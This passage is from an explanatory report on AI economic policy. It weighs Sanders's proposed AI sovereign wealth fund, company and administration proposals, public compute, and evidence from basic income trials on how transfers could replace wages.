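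A typical full-time American worker earns a little over $60,000 a year, so $1,000 is less than a week's pay. The whole $350 billion is about 3 percent of what American workers earned in 2024, which Zuckerman puts at almost $12 trillion. To replace all of that pay with a 5 percent payout, the fund would need $240 trillion, 34 times Sanders's estimate. AI companies would have to grow enormously before the payment could do more than supplement wages.

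Even a $1,000 payout would depend on cash that the companies don't now distribute. The bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that a 5 percent dividend is about ten times what technology companies usually pay, because they reinvest their profits. Many also return cash by buying back shares, which pays only shareholders who sell.

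The table compares Sanders's stake with the smaller stakes that industry advocates have discussed. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported talk of 1 to 5 percent, and The Fulcrum estimated that a 5 percent stake in the main AI companies would be worth about $800 billion.

| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person at 5% | Yearly payment per person at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $160 billion | $23 | $2 |
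| 5% | $800 billion | $117 | $12 |
| 50% (Sanders's estimate) | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $102 |

The one-time tax would in effect recur, because whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or employees, it would owe the fund an equal number. If a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion by selling new shares, it is then worth $110 billion. The fund still owns half, so its stake grows from $50 billion to $55 billion although it paid nothing. The new investors hold $10 billion. The old private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, a loss of half the amount raised. In an offering the size of Anthropic's, they would have lost about $40 billion.

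A company that builds with past profits would not face this cost, because the fund and the private owners would each give up half the cash and get half the return, much as under the cash-flow tax described earlier. Borrowing would also avoid the cost, so the bill would push AI companies toward debt, which makes them more likely to fail when demand drops. It would also create a cliff for young companies, which would owe nothing at $199 million in AI sales but half their equity at $201 million.

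### What the companies and the White House want

The bill's findings cite OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of a fund, but both have proposed much less. OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper calls for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in firms adopting AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory," and Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that it leaves open where the money would come from.

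Gardels quotes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares to a public fund. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own 22 percent of each company after 10 years and half after about 27. Such a slow levy would protect the public less if automation came quickly, but it would give investors time to adjust.

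Anthropic has not endorsed a wealth fund. The web page that Sanders's bill relies on listed such funds among ideas for fast-moving scenarios, but Anthropic added that the proposals did not necessarily represent its position. The company's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) names AI wealth funds only as a candidate for a future in which unemployment exceeds all historical peaks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income, and that universal capital accounts are another option.

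Capital accounts are a form of *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone an ownership stake that pays a return. Unlike a wealth fund, which holds the stake collectively, an account puts it in one person's name. The federal government has begun opening accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and to workers in jobs exposed to AI, funded partly with AI company shares. The company argues that the accounts must start before disruption is visible, because they need years to grow.

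Small investment accounts would not replace wages. At a return of 7 percent, $1,000 deposited at birth becomes about $3,400 after 18 years, and withdrawing 5 percent a year would provide about $170 annually. At the same rates, an account would need about $355,000 at birth to pay $60,000 a year from age 18. Funding accounts of that size for the 3.6 million babies born each year would cost the United States about $1.3 trillion annually.

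Another question is whether people may sell the holdings in their accounts. If they can, the families who save least will end up with little again, as the Moores did in the earlier example, but if they can't, the account won't help someone who has just lost a job. Anthropic would allow withdrawals for costs such as retraining and moving, which would help people through a transition but leave them with less capital afterwards.

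President Donald Trump also likes the idea of public stakes, and said in June 2026 that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders would force companies to give them up (Axios 2026, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*). In July, The Next Web (2026) described a reported OpenAI plan to donate shares, which Anthropic, Google and Meta might join, though none had agreed. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately denied any such plan, and quotes Trump's answer in an October interview: "I might. Maybe I could do that."

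The administration has meanwhile been buying into other industries. By late November it owned stakes in 41 private businesses, and Nvidia could be next, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). These holdings are not a wealth fund. Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025, but a Cato Institute analyst says in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, that an executive order cannot create it.

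The public seems to prefer the larger version. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The wording of such questions affects the answers, and support may not survive a campaign like the one that defeated California's billionaire tax.

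### What Norway and Alaska show

Sanders cites Norway's and Alaska's funds as precedents. Both have lasted for decades, but they differ from his fund in almost every way.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | State oil and gas revenue | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | New shares in AI companies |
| Size per person | More than $390,000 | About $120,000 | About $20,000 |
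| What it owns | Small stakes in thousands of foreign companies | A broad mix of investments | Half of each large American AI company |
| Yearly payout | About 3%, to the government budget | About 5%, which the legislature divides between its budget and dividends | 5%, as Congress decides |

Norway's fund, set up in 1990, now holds more than $2 trillion, according to Zuckerman. It has earned about 6 percent a year since 1998, and more than half its value comes from investment gains. A 3 percent payout is worth more than $11,000 a year per Norwegian, though people receive it as public services instead of checks. An American fund would need about $133 trillion to match Norway's per person.

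Norway's payout limit is a guideline, and the government exceeded it during the pandemic. The limit has otherwise held up well, partly because the fund owns nothing in Norway, so the government has to visibly bring money into the country to spend it. Even so, an essay from the Hoover Institution describes continuing political disputes over which companies the fund should exclude and how it should vote its shares.

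Alaska's politicians have cut the yearly dividend from the state's Permanent Fund while leaving the principal alone. The state constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that dividends depend on yearly appropriations like other spending. The Sanders bill lists recent payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund has more than $89 billion, according to the senator's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Five percent of that would be about $6,000 per resident, so the 2025 dividend was about a sixth of what the fund could pay. Most of the rest went to state government.

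Sanders's fund would be exposed in the same way. Congress would be authorized to spend the fund's 5 percent on checks or on health care, education and housing, but a recession or a war would create pressure to spend it on something else. Canada offers a better model for protecting a fund. Its pension investment board manages more than C$700 billion, keeps the money legally separate from the government's, and appoints its own management. Changing the law that governs the board takes broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government, according to the Hoover Institution.

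A more basic difference, according to the Cato analyst, is that Norway and Alaska saved income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders argues in the bill that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on humanity's books, art and code. This is a good reason for the public to get a share, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. AI's value also comes from chips, engineers and investors' money. A country that takes half of today's companies may get fewer new ones, whereas an oil field stays where it is when the government takes the revenue.

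### When the owner is also the regulator

The public would lose money if share prices fell. Sanders's office says the companies would bear those losses, and it is true that the government would not have paid for its shares. But if the shares dropped by 60 percent, a $1,000 payment would shrink to $400, and any hospital or school that relied on the fund would face a gap. Tax revenue from the same companies would fall at the same time. Fortune (2026) listed the risk of falling share prices among the questions that such a plan leaves open.

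Spreading the investments lowers that risk. A fund meant to insure against automation should probably invest across the whole automated economy, because the income may end up with the owners of chips, power plants or land rather than the companies that build AI models. OpenAI's version, which includes firms that adopt AI, is better insurance in this respect than a fund that holds only the leading AI companies.

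A larger objection is that a government with shares in AI companies would have a reason to favor them. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that such a government would remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI whether or not it is useful. They write that Norway's stakes in oil companies have inhibited its climate policy and have not made the companies greener. The point about the companies is weak, because Norway's fund may own at most 10 percent of any company, too little to steer it. The state's two-thirds ownership of the oil company Equinor would be a better test of whether public ownership can make a company greener.

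A government with a larger stake in AI companies has more to lose from regulating them. If a safety rule lowered the value of $14 trillion of AI companies by a tenth, a government that owned half would lose $700 billion on paper, and one that owned 2 percent would lose $28 billion. Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer taxes on data centers' energy use, but a government that relied on those would also gain when companies built more. An ordinary profits tax also gives a government a reason to avoid rules that hurt AI companies, but a shareholding makes the temptation stronger because the loss shows up in the share price on the day the government announces the rule.

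Bernie Sanders's bill tries to remove the conflict by requiring the fund to put other goals ahead of profit. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint representatives to company boards. These representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial solvency, even when that hurts the company financially. The fund would be a tougher owner but would earn less, since a board that slowed down AI for the public's benefit would also reduce the dividend.

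Cameron argues that the government can't sustainably have both votes and cash, because it must sell its voting shares to get cash. That is true of companies that reinvest everything they earn, but a mature company can pay dividends to shareholders who keep their votes. The conflict should therefore be worst in the next few years, when AI companies need all their money, and milder later.

The most serious worry is concentrating so much power in the state. A single commission would have half the votes in every large American AI company. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative pursues the same goals. American law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing firms to prevent this kind of coordination.

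The safeguards also depend on divided government. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and the commission would have to publish its votes. But the president would choose every commissioner from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so a party that held all three offices would control all seven choices. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the courts could strike down that protection. Congress rejected a similar concentration of power in the 1930s, when it kept Social Security's reserves out of private shares, partly because it feared what such a large owner could do to American business.

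A government could avoid much of this by pursuing income and control separately. Nonvoting shares would bring in money without board seats, and laws can control companies whether or not the government owns any of them. Amodei, for example, proposes requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block their release. Laws are easy to weaken, but so is a commission. Profits from nonvoting shares would still tempt a government to regulate lightly, so its stake in any one company should be small.

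### Public computing power

Governments can also own computing hardware. Existing programs mostly serve researchers, and their budgets are far smaller than what companies spend. In 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American scientists access to computing and data. Its pilot, which began in 2024, relies partly on computing donated by companies. Anthropic's spending commitments alone are roughly 350 times the proposed amount.

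California's version, CalCompute, would be a public cloud for startups, researchers and community groups. It was part of a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed after OpenAI lobbied him to, according to Tech Policy Press. A 2025 law revived it as a planning group that has until January 2027 to report. Europe is spending more. Besides its "AI factories," which are supercomputing centers open to researchers and small firms, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for up to five much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip and its share of the server drew 1.5 kilowatts, all five sites together would use about 750 megawatts, less than the Colossus 2 data center alone.

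Small public systems can still be useful. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, an openly documented language model, on an existing public supercomputer. Nathan Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the leading models, but they want governments to run models like it as a public option that private companies have to beat.

A weaker public model can limit what private companies charge, even if few people use it. Suppose a hospital gets $10 of value from a task done by a private model and $6 from the same task done by a public model that costs $1 to use. The public model would leave the hospital $5 better off, so the private company can charge at most $5, while a monopoly could charge up to $10. The limit disappears if the public model falls so far behind that it can't do the task.

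### Running computers for revenue

Some countries might build computing capacity to earn money from it. Chips are a difficult investment for a slow-moving owner because they lose value so quickly. At the 30 percent a year mentioned earlier, $10 billion of chips would be worth $1.7 billion after five years, and keeping the investment at $10 billion would take about $3 billion of new chips a year.

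The loss isn't certain, because a shortage can keep old chips valuable. But the public system also has to keep up with private buyers. If the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, a public cluster that matches 1 percent of one quarter's sales would match only about 0.06 percent of quarterly sales three years later.

### Giving everyone a share of compute

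In a 2024 podcast, Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of a future model's compute, which they could use, resell or donate. OpenAI's policy paper doesn't go that far, but it argues that access to AI is as basic to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder.

At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, an hour a day on an H100 would be worth $1,000 a year, almost exactly what Sanders promises. Giving every American that daily hour would require about 14 million H100s running around the clock. The chips and their servers would draw nearly 19 gigawatts, about 20 times as much as Colossus 2.

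If people can resell their compute allotment, it is a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute. If they can't, it is worth only what they can use, and many people would have more use for food or rent money. The allotment's one advantage over cash is that a company can't price its holder out of AI during a shortage.

How a government defines the allotment matters more than the allotment's starting size. In Restrepo's model, each worker's pay equals the value of the compute it would take to replace them. A fixed number of chip hours is poor insurance because it loses value whenever cheaper compute drives down pay. A fixed share of all compute is better insurance. In the earlier example, 100 workers each earn the value of one unit of compute. If the public owns a tenth of all compute, each worker gets an additional 0.9 units when the economy has 900 units and 9.9 when it has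 9,900.

### When compute is the better thing to own

Shares are usually a better source of income over several decades than chips. A company replaces its own equipment, and a broad fund still earns money if profits move from chip owners to someone else. To keep a share of all compute, a government would have to buy chips as fast as private companies do, or collect part of all new capacity as a tax.

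Public compute makes more sense for uses that a dividend can't cover. Even a modest public system that could keep tax offices, courts and hospitals running would weaken a private AI supplier's leverage over a government. It could also support research that no company would pay for.

The case is also stronger in countries without large AI companies. Their governments can buy shares abroad at market prices, but they can't tax foreign firms' stock as Sanders would tax American firms' stock. Some of them have spare electricity, land and permits, which they could trade for a fixed portion of a new data center's capacity or for part of its revenue.

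In such a deal, a government could keep the site and leave the chips to the company. Land, buildings and grid connections last for decades, so the government could collect rent on them through several generations of chips. It would earn less than a chip owner during a shortage, and its rent would fall if other regions built enough power. But it would not have to replace $3 billion of equipment every year, and it would still have the site when the company left.

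## How transfers could replace wages

A government that taxes capital or owns shares in AI companies still has to get the money to people who no longer earn much. It must choose who receives the payments, how large they are and how they grow, whether they come as cash or goods, and whether people have to work for them.

### Who receives the payments and what they cost

Most benefits today go to people who are poor, old, sick or out of work. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) argues that, while most people earn wages, this works better than paying everyone because it directs limited money to those who need it most. If labor loses most of its value, nearly everyone will need help, so sorting people by need will save little. Sorting will also become harder, since income from capital is much harder to measure than pay. A *universal basic income*, a regular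 cash payment to everyone without conditions, then looks better than targeted benefits. Korinek and Juelfs propose starting a small one now that would grow automatically if wages decline.

The table shows what a basic income would cost in the United States, assuming annual output of about $32 trillion and a population of 342 million, including children.

| Yearly payment per person | Total cost | Share of output today | Share of output if output doubles |
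|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $4.1 trillion | 13% | 6% |
| $36,000 | $12.3 trillion | 38% | 19% |

The smaller payment would cost about half of current American tax revenue. The larger one would cost about as much as American workers earned in 2024, far more than all taxes now raise. If output doubled and taxes still took a quarter of it, the larger payment would use about three quarters of the revenue, leaving little for schools, health care and defense.

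These gross costs overstate how much money would change hands. Suppose a 12.8 percent tax on all income funds the $12,000 payments. Someone with the average income per person, about $94,000, would pay about $12,000 in tax and receive the same amount back. Someone with $20,000 would gain about $9,400 a year, and someone with $500,000 would lose about $52,000. The real loss to the economy comes from the tax discouraging work and saving, and its size depends on the choice of tax.

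A "universal" payment usually covers the residents or citizens of one country. Korinek and Juelfs argue that a payment meant to maximize everyone's welfare should cover the whole world. In 2022 they calculated that $100 a year for each of 7.9 billion people would cost $790 billion, about the combined profits of the ten most profitable companies in 2021. No institution can raise that much internationally, so people in countries without AI companies would depend on foreign aid and charity.

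### What trials have found

Researchers have tested unconditional payments in several countries.

| Place | Payment | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 people with low incomes, aged 21–40 | Participation in the labor market fell by 4.1 percentage points, and hours by one to two a week |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for three years | 107 people living alone, aged 21–40 | No change in employment, about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
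| Finland | €560 a month for two years | 2,000 unemployed people | No effect on employment |
| Kenya | About $22.50 a month for 12 years | Every adult in the chosen villages | No change in total hours after about two years |
| Alaska | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Nearly every resident | No effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points |

The American trial, which the nonprofit OpenResearch led in Texas and Illinois, is the most informative about work. The payment raised household income by about 40 percent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares the recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. Recipients and their partners worked less, so for every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. People mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better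 jobs, and the number who earned degrees did not rise significantly. They spent nearly all the money, mainly on everyday goods and services. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely.

The German trial was too small to rule out an effect on employment as large as the American one, though it is often described as showing that people keep working. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same employment rate among recipients as among the 1,580 people in the comparison group, but with only 107 recipients, the trial could rule out only changes of more than 5 percentage points. Weekly hours fell by a similar amount in both countries. The two trials are therefore consistent with a modest reduction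 in work. Both the public and academic experts had overestimated the effect in Germany, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026).

The trials differ much more on well-being. In the United States, it improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level. In Germany, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found better mental health and higher life satisfaction throughout the three years, and 91 percent of the average gain remained in the 18 months after the payments ended. Recipients saved about a third of the money, gave away 7 to 8 percent, and spent more time with friends. Bohmann and colleagues think the money did more good in Germany because each recipient lived alone and controlled all of it, while American recipients shared it in households that averaged three people. Germany's nearly universal health insurance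 and stronger safety net could also explain the difference. The two trials differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

Employment results from smaller American pilots look more favorable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people working by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. Only four of the 30 trials had at least 500 recipients, so noisy results from small pilots can dominate a simple average. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight because it was large, lasted three years, and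 kept 96 percent of its participants until the final survey.

The Kenyan trial is the largest, with 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that recipients moved from paid farm work to running their own businesses, mostly shops. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 percent, and their income after costs nearly doubled. Consumption rose by 5 percent, almost all of it food, and depression fell. Two of the researchers are directors of GiveDirectly, the charity that made the payments.

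The results for Finland and Alaska come from earlier studies that Bernhard and colleagues cite. The Finnish trial compared basic income with ordinary unemployment benefits, so it shows the effect of removing conditions more than the effect of extra money. Alaska's dividend is far too small to live on, but it is useful for studying effects on a whole economy because the state pays nearly everyone. When residents have more to spend, local firms may hire more people, which could keep total employment steady even if some recipients choose to work less.

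### What trials in a wage economy can't show

These trials are good evidence that a basic income would not lead most workers to quit in today's economy, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which few people earn wages.

Most trials are too small to change prices or wages. Paying a hundred people in a country of more than 80 million won't lead employers to raise pay or landlords to raise rents, but paying everyone might lead to both.

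In the American and German trials, the payments were also temporary and came on top of other income. An American who gave up a job would have had to live on $12,000 a year and look for work again when the payments stopped. Even Kenya's 12-year commitment is a supplement, equal to about 15 percent of village spending. In the intermediate scenario, the payment might be most of a person's income for life.

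Donors paid for the trials in Germany and Kenya, so the money added to local spending without taking any away. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that each dollar in a separate Kenyan program generated about $2.50 of local economic activity. A national government that taxed some people to pay others would probably get a much smaller boost, because the people it taxed would spend less.

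The main question in these trials, whether payments reduce working hours, would also matter less if machines did nearly all the work. When labor produces most output, a drop in hours makes the country poorer and reduces tax revenue. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that lower tax and social insurance revenue added about 7.5 percent to the cost of the German payments. If machines produced nearly everything, people could work less while leaving others almost no worse off. It would then matter more whether people lived well without jobs, and no trial has tested that.

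### How the payment should grow

A payment fixed in dollars becomes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. At the 18 percent yearly growth of the full-automation scenarios described earlier, a basic income that starts at 13 percent of output would fall to about 0.5 percent after 20 years.

Korinek and Juelfs would tie the payment to all income that doesn't come from labor. The table compares this rule with two others, assuming that output doubles while labor's share falls from 60 to 20 percent. The last column shows the pre-tax income of someone who owns no capital, which is the payment plus the average wage per person.

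| Rule | Payment | Share of output | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $12,000 | 13% | $68,000 |
| Payment stays fixed | $12,000 | 6% | $49,000 |
| Payment grows with output | $24,000 | 13% | $61,000 |
| Payment grows with non-labor income | $48,000 | 26% | $85,000 |

Only the last rule makes up for the lost wages, because the payment rises both when the economy grows and when income moves from workers to owners. The payment takes about 32 percent of the income that goes to owners throughout. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also favors a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by capital taxes, as one of the few policies that could permanently reduce inequality.

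The rule has some drawbacks. Part of capital income only replaces worn-out equipment, so a government should tie the payment to what remains after depreciation. Profits also fall sharply in recessions, so the formula should use an average over several years. In a country where foreigners own most of the capital, the formula could set payments higher than the government can collect in tax.

Governments often adjust benefits for consumer prices, which could work badly if automation makes many goods cheaper while housing stays scarce. Suppose a household spends 70 percent of its budget on automated goods and 30 percent on housing. If automated goods become 90 percent cheaper and rents rise by half, its cost of living falls by 48 percent, and so would a payment tied to consumer prices. The household could still buy what it bought before, but people whose incomes had risen would outbid it for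 housing.

An automatic rule can also make a payment harder to cut because politicians have to vote openly to break it, though Alaska's experience suggests that only constitutional protection is reliable. The Kenyan trial shows why the promise of future payments matters. After two years, villages promised ten more years of monthly payments had received about the same amount as villages whose payments were ending. Revenues and the number of businesses had grown more in the villages that expected further payments, although these differences were only borderline significant. People who worry that next year's budget will cut their basic income may save it or use it cautiously, and benefit less from it.

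### Cash, goods and rents

If the supply of housing is fixed, landlords can absorb part of a cash payment. Song shows how large that part is when a government moves money between two groups:

rise in rents per dollar moved = (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *o*)

Here *s*, *t* and *o* are the shares of an extra dollar that recipients, taxpayers and landlords, respectively, spend on housing. Suppose recipients spend 30 cents of an extra dollar on housing, while taxpayers and landlords spend 10 cents. Total rents then rise by 22 cents for every dollar transferred. If recipients and taxpayers spend the same share, rents don't change.

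This result is less alarming for payments that replace wages than for a new benefit added to wages today. If a payment only replaces lost wages, people have about as much to spend on housing as before, so rents should not rise above their old level. Rents would rise if the payment gave poorer people more than they used to earn, but those people would also get a larger share of the housing.

Landlords can raise rents more easily when people can spend a benefit only on rent. The economist Gabrielle Fack estimates that when France extended its housing benefit in the 1990s, rents for new claimants rose by 78 cents for every extra euro of benefit. Cash should raise rents less, because a tenant facing a higher rent can choose a smaller apartment and keep the difference.

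Evidence on cash and prices is more reassuring. Banerjee and colleagues found no detectable change in consumer prices at markets near the Kenyan villages, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. However, villagers' own estimates of the value of land they already owned rose by more than all the cash they had received. Some of the increase came from new buildings and other improvements, and some probably reflected a belief that the villages had become better places to live. Because people rarely sold land to test these estimates, they are weak evidence that landowners captured the payments. They do fit the theory, since traders can bring in more food but not more land.

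A government can also provide goods directly. Recipients are usually better off with cash, because they can buy the same goods or something they want more. Song finds that direct provision is cheapest when the goal is to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of something, because none of the money goes to anything else. It makes the most sense in these cases:

- *Needs differ widely.* An equal payment gives too much to a healthy person and too little to someone with cancer. Public health care or insurance works better.
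- *The government can add to supply.* Building public housing gives people homes and pushes rents down, while cash only increases demand. In a Mexican experiment by Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran, truckloads of free food lowered village food prices by about 4 percent, while cash of the same value raised them very slightly.
- *Nobody can add to supply.* A government could share out access to publicly owned beaches or city land with points that people can't sell. Song shows that equal points give equal access, but they are wasteful when some people value the thing much more than others, because nobody can trade.

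The best policy for a fully automated economy is probably to give people cash for most things, provide public health care, and build more housing wherever land allows. Where there isn't enough land to build more, a land value tax can recover what landlords gain.

### Subsidies and retraining while wages still matter

If only some jobs disappear, a government may want to help people keep earning. A *wage subsidy*, such as the American Earned Income Tax Credit, tops up low pay. Suppose a worker will accept no less than $15 an hour for a job that a machine can do for $14. A subsidy of $1 an hour, about $2,000 a year, keeps her employed and costs much less than supporting her without work.

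The subsidy becomes expensive if machines keep improving. If the machine's cost falls by 30 percent a year, the subsidy must rise to $5.20 an hour after one year and $10.20 after three. By then the government is paying two thirds of her wage to keep her in a job that a machine could do for $4.80 an hour. A subsidy therefore makes most sense when the drop in wages is temporary, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario of a sudden burst of automation. Even then, nobody would know in advance whether wages would recover.

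A work subsidy draws more people into jobs, so employers can offer lower wages and keep part of the subsidy. An unconditional payment lets some people work less, which makes labor scarcer and raises wages for the rest. Korinek and Juelfs call this a multiplier effect and add that better-off workers can also insist on better working conditions. The effect disappears once machines can do the same jobs, because the cost of the machines then limits pay.

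Retraining has a similar limit. If a course costs $20,000, including lost pay, and raises earnings by $5,000 a year, it takes four years to pay off. A worker whose new occupation is automated after three years would have been better off with the cash. The economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of job programs and found that average effects on employment were close to zero at first, with larger gains two to three years after people finished. Those gains might come too late if automation is fast. Retraining is more likely to pay off for work that people want a person to do, such as nursing, though pay will fall if too many people retrain for the same jobs.

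### Whether people should have to work

Economists disagree about whether governments should tie payments to work as labor loses value, as Korinek and Lockwood note. Korinek and Juelfs argue that a government trying to maximize total well-being would do the opposite and let the least productive workers stop first. In their model, the lowest wage that makes an hour of work worthwhile is

value of an hour of free time ÷ value of one more dollar

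The lowest wage at which people will choose to work rises as a society gets richer, because an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. Suppose a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone, and someone living on $20,000 a year would work for $10 an hour but no less. If payments raised her income to $80,000, she would want at least $40 an hour. If machines had meanwhile cut her wage to $5 an hour, each hour she was required to work would produce $5 of output and take free time worth $40 to her.

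Some people would keep working anyway because they enjoy it. In the model, someone who likes her job enough should keep it even if her output is worth nothing. A basic income lets her do that and lets people who dislike their jobs leave.

The argument for encouraging work is that people may ignore some of its benefits. Work can help others, for example by creating friendships or political stability, and it can help workers in ways they overlook, such as giving structure to their days. Korinek and Juelfs calculate the right subsidy by adding the two:

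subsidy per hour = benefit to others + benefit to the worker that the worker overlooks

If an hour at a community workshop is worth $4 to the neighbors and $3 more to the worker than she realizes, the subsidy for that hour should be $7. The subsidy can also be negative when an activity harms others. For example, commuters slow each other down, and people who work long hours for status make others feel they have to do the same.

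These benefits are hard to measure. People disagree about what work is good for, and a rule based on the majority's view would impose that view on everyone else. Governments could also produce many of these benefits without jobs, for example by funding clubs, sports or adult education. Work requirements are therefore a poor default, although the public support for a federal job guarantee mentioned earlier suggests that voters may want them.

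A government could instead require companies to create jobs. Korinek and Juelfs describe a rule that would make companies hire a certain number of people for each million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. If the penalty were $30,000 for each missing worker, a company would pay up to $30,000 to hire someone whose work it didn't need. People would take enjoyable jobs for less, so competition would push companies to make the jobs pleasant. What the workers produced would hardly matter, and the rule would work much like a tax on profits that paid for a basic income with a work requirement.

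Evidence on job loss suggests that work has benefits besides wages. In a review that Korinek and Juelfs cite, Jennie Brand found that losing a job harms mental and physical health, strains families, leads people to withdraw from others, and lowers their children's educational attainment. Bohmann and colleagues think their German recipients felt better partly because they kept their jobs, which gave them a routine, contact with other people and a sense of purpose. Their results can't show whether money would have the same effect on people without jobs.

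By contrast, people on average become happier when they retire, according to research that Korinek and Juelfs cite. They suggest the difference arises because society sees retirees as having earned their rest and has customs and institutions to support them. If so, losing work would do less harm once it happened to nearly everyone. But many retirees chose when to stop, and most had decades to prepare and a pension to live on. Someone who loses a job at 35 may have none of these advantages.

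Korinek and Juelfs expect people to need perhaps a generation to find purpose and company outside work. Until then, they would support jobs for people who want them, without making anyone's income depend on having one.
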